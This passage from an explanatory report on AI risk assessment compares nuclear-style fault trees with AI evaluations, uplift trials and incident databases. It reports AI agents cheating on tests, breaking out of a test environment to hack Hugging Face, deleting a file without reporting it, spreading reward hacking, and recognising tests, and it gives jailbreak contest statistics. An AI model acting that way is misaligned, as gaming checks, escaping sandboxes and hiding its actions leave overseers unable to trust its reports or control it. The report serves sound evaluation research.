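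Including other countries adds data, but what to count becomes debatable. Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011 bring the total to five meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. But Chernobyl had a Soviet design that the Reactor Safety Study did not cover, and a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. An analyst who leaves out Chernobyl and counts Fukushima as one accident gets a rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years.

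Another way to test a method is to see whether different teams get the same answer. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a series of benchmark exercises in which teams independently analysed the same parts of a nuclear plant. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human error exercise, which covered routine maintenance tests and operators' responses to a malfunction. Their estimates for the same tasks differed by orders of magnitude, partly because the teams modelled the tasks differently. Separately, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has objected that nuclear plants' risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows.

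The Joint Research Centre later helped run a similar exercise, ASSURANCE, in which seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage site. They again differed widely on how often particular accidents would happen, but the teams that used probabilistic methods largely agreed on which accidents ranked highest. This only partly supports the NRC's 1979 position that comparisons between accident sequences deserve more trust than absolute probabilities, because teams with the same training can share the same blind spots.

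*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) argued that there is not enough evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for purpose. It added that blaming bad results on bad practice, as defenders of the method tend to do, helps only if people can recognise a flawed assessment, and it organised the known flaws into a scale for judging how mature an assessment is. *Validity and Validation of Safety-Related Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) found that researchers had paid much less attention to whether such analyses are valid than industry's heavy use of them would suggest.

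Despite these criticisms, probabilistic risk assessment has helped engineers find weak points they had overlooked, such as small leaks. But Europe's Code of Practice for AI requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, which is the kind of number nuclear engineers have had the most trouble defending.

### How general-purpose AI differs

Reactor analysts have an advantage in listing possible failures because a large amount of radioactivity can escape only if the fuel melts. They can start from that one event and work backwards. Even so, Lewis and colleagues considered a mathematically complete list impossible and asked only for reasonable assurance that the omissions were small.

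General-purpose AI has no single central accident comparable to fuel melting in a reactor. A model might help someone commit fraud, design a weapon or cut off a city's electricity, and each harm needs a separate tree of events that includes people and organisations the developer knows nothing about. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts can specify and bound the failures of nuclear and aerospace systems but not those of frontier AI, which operates in open-ended environments. They add that language models can fail in ways that hide the errors in their output. An instrument can show that a pump has stopped, but a chatbot's wrong answer may look just like a right one.

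An AI system can also create new failure paths. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that satisfies its objective in a way its designers did not anticipate. A fault tree drawn beforehand would not contain that path.

Nuclear risk estimates depend on stable designs. The NRC warned readers of the Reactor Safety Study not to multiply its meltdown figure by 1,000 to predict the risk from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because later reactors would have different designs. Even the most similar reactor in the study can't be compared directly with Three Mile Island, because the two manufacturers' steam generators differ.

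AI systems change much faster than nuclear plants or aircraft. Developers release new models and retrain old ones, and customers connect them to new tools. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Nuclear methods are too slow to keep up with such changes. The first precursor report came out in 1982, three years after the last event it covered, and the NRC did not finish analysing the events of 1982 and 1983 until 1997. A three-year delay is tolerable for a plant that runs for 40 years, but an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period.

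An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. A modern neural network has no separate parts with failure rates to look up. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can analyze one this way, despite research into models' internal workings.

Safeguards added around a model may not fail independently. Suppose a company uses one AI system to answer requests and another to block dangerous answers, and each misses 1% of disguised requests for help with a weapon. If the misses are independent, one disguised request in 10,000 gets past both. If the company built both systems from the same model, the same disguise might fool both, and the figure could be as high as one in 100.

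A flaw in a general-purpose model can affect everyone who uses it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals rely on one model, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals have one in a typical year. If all the failures come from a single flaw in the model, all 1,000 hospitals fail together once in 100 years on average, and none fail in the other years. The expected number of failures is ten a year in both cases, but hospitals can send patients to their neighbours only in the first. An analyst who studied one hospital at a time would miss this difference, because each hospital's risk is 1% a year in both cases.

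Rasmussen's team could estimate the chance of a meltdown that had never happened because it had failure data on pumps, valves and pipes. The 19,400 later reports came from plants with similar equipment, a legal duty to report and inspectors on site. AI developers have no comparable collection of failures, and building one would be difficult while the models keep changing. A record of how often last year's model gave dangerous advice is weak evidence about a new model with different training and safeguards. Analysts therefore have to estimate the probabilities for many branches of a tree from test results or expert judgement, both of which have their own problems.

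Criminals study the defences of a company or an AI model and adapt their attacks, whereas a faulty pump does not adapt to a reactor's emergency cooling system. Touzet and colleagues describe an attacker who sends fraudulent emails and uses the first 100 failures to improve the next attempt. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent, with a fixed chance of success, will underestimate the risk.

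The error can be large. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 39%. If the attacker learns quickly enough to double the success rate after every ten failures, that chance rises to about 96%. The attacker may also switch to a different target or method, which changes the structure of the tree as well as its probabilities. An AI system that can discover new weaknesses raises the same problem even without a human attacker.

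### What can carry over

Researchers who adapt these methods for AI accept most of these differences, but argue that the causal structure is still useful without nuclear-style failure data. Jackson and colleagues draw inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study because it broke down a complex disaster into smaller, observable events. Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree that begins with the release of a model able to write very convincing fraudulent messages. The branches cover whether criminals adapt it for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The last outcome is a widespread power failure. The tree has the same form as the reactor study's and shows where a defender could interrupt the attack.

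Wisakanto and colleagues express probabilities as broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact figures. Assessors must record the evidence and assumptions behind each band so that others can challenge them. The framework's website, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, acknowledges that different assessors may choose different probabilities, that some evaluations will quickly become outdated, and that the method may miss unforeseen risks.

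Lewis and colleagues gave similar advice in 1978. Where data was inadequate, they recommended using the trees to map accident sequences and stating the limits of knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" anything beyond upper or lower bounds. There is therefore a strong case for transferring the structure, but a weaker one for the bands. Even a tenfold band may be too narrow for AI, because teams in the benchmark exercises disagreed by more than that about nuclear plants, where they had far better information.

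Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has a deeper objection, which applies to the structure of fault trees as well. Fault trees usually look for parts that fail, but accidents in complex systems often happen when every part works as designed. She discusses NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its legs jolted as they unfolded. The sensors registered the movement, and the software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

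Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats the whole system, including its operators and managers, as a set of control loops. The analyst looks for instructions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and then asks why they might be given. Touzet and colleagues apply this to the release of a language model. In their scenario, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, the human who could override it acts too late, and the user receives instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The delay might be within the company's normal working hours, so a search for broken parts could easily miss it.

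A fault tree can include an interaction like this once someone has thought of it, so Leveson's objection is mainly about how analysts find scenarios. The objection is serious for AI because many of the worst scenarios involve a model competently doing what someone asked. But STPA does not produce probabilities, so a company that used it well would have a better list of ways its model could cause harm and would still need another method to estimate how likely each one is.

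## What do tests of AI models reveal about risk?

A test shows what a model did on particular tasks, with particular tools and instructions. Tests are the main evidence about a new model before its release, and they can sometimes show that a danger is absent. They cannot give the probability of harm on their own, because harm also depends on who uses the model, how often, and what defences are in place.

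Suppose testers give a model 40 hacking tasks and it completes 22 of them, a score of 55%. Its developer wants to know how much damage criminals could do with it. Getting from the score to an answer takes several assumptions:

```
The model solved 22 of 40 hacking tasks
  |
  |  if the tasks measure hacking ability
  v
It has at least this much hacking ability
  |
  |  if the testers brought out everything it can do
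  v
It has no more ability than this
  |
  |  if real networks resemble the test
  v
It could break into real companies about this often
  |
  |  if criminals use it and the break-ins do damage
  v
It adds this much harm
```

The 55% is itself uncertain. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40), or about 8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 40% to 70%. A second model that solved 26 tasks would score ten points higher, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 380 tasks. Testers can write that many short questions, but they could hardly write that many realistic break-ins that would each take an expert days. More realistic tests therefore tend to have fewer tasks and give less precise results.

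### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability the testers want to measure. An arithmetic exam written in difficult English has poor construct validity, because a good mathematician can fail it by misreading the questions.

For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They found widespread problems in how researchers defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

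Many hacking benchmarks consist of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out that even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, but it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in only three of ten attempts.

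One model can also get very different scores on different hacking tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 59% success rate for OpenAI's model on one set of attack scenarios. On another set, which uses real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 63% of "Easy" challenges, 30% of "Medium" ones, 39% of "Hard" ones and no "Elite" ones. Unless the difference is due to chance, the higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that human difficulty ratings are a poor guide to what an AI finds difficult.

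Cheating can also make a score misleading. The US standards agency NIST describes "solution contamination", in which a model solves a task using information it would not have in the realistic setting. If three of the 22 successes in the example came from answers the model found online, it solved only 19 tasks itself, or 48%.

AISI found cheating by all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it checked in its own hacking tests. According to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, trying to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating, and treats the rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases. AISI staff manually check the capability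 results it publishes.

Discarding runs in which a model cheats doesn't fully solve the problem when the test is about hacking. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). A tester who marked those runs as invalid would discard the strongest evidence of what the agents could do.

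Scores for safe behaviour can depend on how a test item is worded. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks covering the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. They reworded each item in several ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace, then tested 18 models. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when they counted only a model's worst response to each item than when they averaged its responses.

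Some of this fall probably comes from how the worst-case score is calculated. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering safely each time, whatever the wording, would average 90 points. If each item had five versions, it would answer all five safely only 59% of the time, so its worst-case score would be 59. The rewording was also imperfect, since a human checker judged that 83% of the sampled versions still tested the original harm. The worst-case score is still useful for estimating misuse, because a criminal who gets a refusal can rephrase the request.

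### Under-elicitation

Testers under-elicit a model when they fail to bring out its full ability, for example by giving it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little computing time. Their results then understate the model's ability, and a more patient criminal may bring out more of it.

Test results depend heavily on how much computing a model is allowed to use. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) varied the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for each simulated attack. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no extra skill.

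The institute also tracks the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A fixed limit makes it fairer to compare old and new models, but it is a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do. In a later AISI test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times that limit, and cost only $168.

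Nobody can prove that they have found a model's full ability, but testers can increase the budget in stages and report whether the score is still rising. If it is, the last score is a poor estimate of the maximum.

### External validity and the evaluation gap

A result has external validity if it holds outside the conditions of the test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. The error can go in either direction. A model may do well on well-defined tasks but fail in a messy workplace, or fail in the laboratory but succeed once customers give it better tools.

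*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly warns that in defensive work, a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real weaknesses. The government therefore held weekly sessions in which specialists used the models to scan its public code.

One response is to make tests more realistic, and AISI has gone further than most. Its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weak route for models to find.

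AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy without human help in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its networks before.

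This is strong evidence that the two models can plan and complete a long attack on a well-protected network. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so the sample size is one for estimating how many real companies the model could break into.

The conditions of the test also differed from those of a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists many of them. Some made the task easier than a real attack would be, and others may have made it harder:

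| Condition | Likely error if someone applies the success rate to real companies |
|---|---|
| No security staff watching or responding | Too high |
| OpenAI's safeguards switched off | Too high for ordinary users of the public model |
| A setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start | Too high for an outsider, less so for an attacker already inside |
| Small network with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since there are fewer ways in but also less to search |
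| No human expert guiding the model, and limited time and tools | Too low |

The missing security staff are hard to correct for because real organisations respond to attacks so differently. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes recent attacks that a US government team staged on two organisations. The team got initial access to both, but a water facility quickly detected and blocked the attack, while a government body failed to act on its security alerts. Zero Energy is more like the government body than the water facility, and nobody knows what share of companies are too.

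Switching off the safeguards made sense for measuring ability, because a refusal would have hidden what the model could do. But the 100% success rate therefore does not apply to a member of the public using the released model. Estimating that person's chance of success would also require the probability of getting past the safeguards, which the test did not measure.

### From ability to harm

Tests may show that a model has an ability that criminals do not need. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that hacking tests leave out most of what determines risk. Analysts also need to know how much damage the likely attackers want to do, and whether the model makes attacks cheaper, harder to detect, easier to carry out in large numbers or possible for beginners.

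They tried this approach on chatbots that help hackers. They wrote 100 neutrally phrased technical questions that an attacker might ask during an operation, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered 90% to 99% of the questions, and 33% to 55% of their responses were correct. On an existing benchmark of openly criminal requests, the same models complied 8% to 34% of the time. A developer who relied on the older benchmark would have greatly overestimated how well its models' refusals worked against a discreet attacker.

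Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless judged the risk only moderate. The chatbots sped up familiar techniques but didn't allow attacks on a new scale, and a complete novice could not use them to carry out an attack from start to finish.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's discussion of phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, shows how a test can measure the wrong thing. Language models could write convincing emails by 2023, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. An industry group saw a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages deliberately unconvincing so that only the most gullible reply. A test of how fluently a model writes would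 not measure its value to those scammers.

This is a good argument against treating a score as a risk, but the "moderate" rating has its own weaknesses. It rests on the two researchers' judgement of each factor, with no estimate of how many attackers would use the chatbots or what they would gain. It also applies to models from 2024, which could answer questions about an attack but were far from completing on their own one like Zero Energy.

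The dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues shows how much a model's rating can depend on judgement. It combines a safety score *s* with a measure of general capability *c*, both out of 100, using the formula *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where the user sets the weight *w* with a slider. Suppose model A scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and model B scores 70 and 30. A rates higher when *w* is 0, by 80 to 70, but B rates higher when *w* is 0.5, by 70 to 57. The test data are the same in both cases and do not determine which weight is right. Converting scores into the probabilities used in a risk model is a separate problem.

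### What cheating rates measure

Some tests measure propensity instead of capability. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks without being asked to. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

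GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and a business choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash has good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra.

The published rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it may differ from the rate in any particular job. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. A company whose agents did only that kind of task would see cheating at 25 times the published rate.

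With only 25 scenarios, the test can miss a model that cheats occasionally. If a model doesn't cheat in any of them, and they are a random sample of the situations it will face at work, it could still cheat in as many as 11% of those situations (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). But the scenarios are not a random sample, because researchers wrote them to catch known kinds of cheating, so the true limit could be higher or lower.

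An agent's behaviour can also depend on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the rate reached 94% when they saw that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that rarely cheats alone will rarely cheat in a large team.

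Even counting how often models cheat is difficult. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and proposes planting opportunities to cheat so that software can automatically detect when a model takes one. This makes the count more trustworthy, but models may respond differently to planted opportunities than to ones nobody designed.

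Models can sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour during one is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much harm the cheating does. At 0.8%, a million tasks would produce 8,000 cheats, which could all be trivial or could include a few disasters. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes situations. This view has some support from Anthropic research, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But that finding does not establish that the model with the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tasks would also be the safest in charge of a power station. Even at a constant rate, cheating can become more dangerous over time. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable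 models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

### When a test can rule out a risk

Capability tests have practical advantages over other evidence. AISI could run three models on the same network and see a clear difference, and another laboratory with a copy of the network could repeat the test. Even at GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429, a run is cheap compared with a trial that pays people to attempt a task with and without AI.

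Tests are most useful when a model clearly lacks an ability that the harm requires. If a model fails all 40 tasks in a test, its success rate on tasks of that kind is probably below about 7%. If the tasks are also much easier than a real attack, and the testers used good tools and a generous budget, the developer can reasonably rule out the model carrying out such an attack alone. The developer doesn't need to know how many criminals there are or how much damage they would do, because the attack fails if the model can't complete a necessary step.

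The reasoning fails if the testers did not try hard enough. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures are only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The conclusion can also stop being true when someone gives the model better tools. A model that fails alone may still be dangerous when it assists a skilled person, which the Zero Energy test did not examine.

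The main difficulty with the most advanced models is that they now pass tests for dangerous abilities. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. It has since concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets that level, and AISI's results support the rating. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability, although the rating does not show that an attack is likely.

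Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss another argument for capability tests, which is that they give early warning of which abilities may become dangerous. Recent events fit this argument. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's earlier network in April 2026. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The tests gave several months' notice that attacks might increase, but did not indicate when or by how much.

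Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to show that the safeguards work, and the results of safeguard tests depend on what the testers count. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in its public contests, and 2.8% of the messages got past a safeguard. But 1,179 of the participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. The 26% figure is more relevant to a developer worried about a single determined attacker, although people who enter such contests are probably more skilled than most criminals.

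## What do trials with people and incident records add?

Trials with people measure how much a model helps someone carry out a task, and incident records count harms that have already happened. Both give more direct evidence of real risk than a test of the model alone. But the largest laboratory trial so far was too small to reliably detect a doubling in novices' success, and the records of the autumn 2026 cyberattacks do not show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

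### How an uplift trial works

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. This tends to make the two groups similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. If people chose for themselves, the AI users might be more determined than the others.

A trial's result applies only to the people and conditions in the trial. A chatbot might triple the success rate of students who would otherwise have only a textbook, but not help experts who have a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends dropping the label "human uplift study" and stating which AI system the researchers tested, on whom, for what outcome and compared with what alternative.

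These trials usually compare AI with the internet alone, because a would-be attacker can already use a search engine. Choosing the participants is harder. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls a truly representative group "probably impossible". Researchers can't randomly sample future terrorists, so they mostly recruit students, who may give up sooner than someone with a cause, or may learn faster.

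### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outscore 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial in which Active Site, another non-profit, tested whether models this good at answering questions would make beginners better in a real laboratory.

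Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but firewalls blocked AI tools and nobody was allowed to ask for outside help. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

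Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other measures tended to favour the AI group. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is the most informative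 result in the study, but it deserves less weight than the main outcome because they had not planned the analysis in advance.

Several findings may help explain why models that beat virologists helped beginners so little. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences, and a novice may not recognise the errors. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photo of their work to the model, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

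The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks.

### How many people does a trial need?

Hong and colleagues chose about 75 people per group because they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. They were too optimistic about the novices, as were the forecasters and specialists whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. When success is rare, a trial needs many more people to show a difference.

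The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²
```

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. A rise from 5% to 20% would need about 70 per group.

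A trial with 75 people per group would probably detect a quadrupling of a 5% success rate by AI, but would detect a doubling only about one time in five. Hong and colleagues calculated a similar result for their own trial. Given the 6.6% success rate in their internet group, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%.

A null result from a trial with 75 people per group is only weak evidence against AI doubling a 5% success rate. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the rate to 10% and that it has no effect. The trial will find no significant difference 95% of the time if AI has no effect, and 79% of the time if AI doubles the rate. After a null result, the official should therefore raise the probability of no effect from 50% to about 55%, which is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.79). A null result with 430 people per group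 would raise it to about 83%.

The Boston trial is still useful evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025. It also gave later researchers a measured success rate for novices without AI, which METR notes had been a major point of disagreement.

### Trials at a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants answered biology questions and wrote code with or without AI. The reported odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The share of correct answers rose by a slightly smaller factor, from about 5% to over 17%. On one set of long written virology answers, the AI group scored slightly lower than the group that used the internet without AI (0.534 against 0.582).

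*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares these trials with earlier ones, including a trial of GPT-4 by OpenAI and a small laboratory study by Anthropic. Most had few participants:

| Trial | People | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Written tasks | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
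| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | AI group did better, but too few people to tell |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | 57 | Computer | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory | Success ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of the laboratory trials in the table tested experts, who may be closer to being able to cause a disaster and may benefit more from using a model. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

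Hacking takes place at a computer, so a trial can come closer to the real activity. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for penetration testing, in which testers attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired participants with similar experience and gave an AI coding agent to one randomly chosen person in each pair. Everyone then had eight hours on a copy of the same network.

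The AI users found more genuine weaknesses on more machines, and more of them got into the internal part of the network, though the highest individual score went to someone without AI. The AI users also attacked machines outside the permitted area far more often. Yu and colleagues also ran the same AI agent on its own, and it failed to get into any internal machine. A developer who had tested only the model would have missed how much it helped skilled people. With 20 people per group, however, the trial shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

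### Why the results age

Developers released four new frontier models during the Boston trial. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the last session, so participants used older models for most of the summer. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and warned that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from the newest models.

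The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Finding people who could run it was a bigger obstacle than money. METR suggests running large trials about every six months, each covering several models, with quicker tests in between. This schedule would work if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download.

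A finding of no uplift becomes outdated faster than a finding of uplift. If novices could do something dangerous with last year's model, they can probably still do it with this year's, unless the developer has improved the safeguards. But novices who failed with last year's model may succeed with the next one, or with the same model after more practice or with better tools.

### What incident databases count

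Incident records involve real users and victims, so they avoid the artificial conditions of a trial. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. People submit reports of harm or near-harm, mostly news articles, and editors group them into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the world's news for AI incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity. All three depend heavily on journalists, so they will probably miss any harm that never made the news.

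A count of incidents can rise while the rate per use falls. If a database records 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, while use of AI triples, incidents per use have fallen by a third. Developers know how much people use their models, but to calculate a rate, an analyst also needs to know which uses could have caused the harm. For crime, the right denominator is the number of attempts, which nobody knows because criminals do not report the attempts that fail.

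The numerator, the number of recorded incidents, is unreliable too. A faked video of a politician may lead to dozens of articles, while someone who loses their savings to a fraudster may never learn that AI wrote the messages. That number can also rise because editors and journalists have become more interested in AI.

Statisticians sometimes estimate how many incidents go unrecorded by comparing two lists. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The first list then contains half of the second. If the lists are independent, it also contains about half of all incidents, so the true total is about 100 × 80 ÷ 40, or 200. But two lists that rely on the same newspapers will overlap more than independent ones would, so this method would underestimate the total.

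A legal duty to report makes incident records less dependent on news coverage, as it did for nuclear plants. The new duties for AI developers, such as New York's 72-hour rule, cover critical safety incidents at a few large companies. They will miss many crimes committed with models that anyone can download and run privately.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Japan has a much broader duty. Companies must report a breach of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds the figure for September. The size of the increase depends on the comparison:

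| Period | Reports | Reports per day | October's daily rate compared with this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 | 15 times higher |
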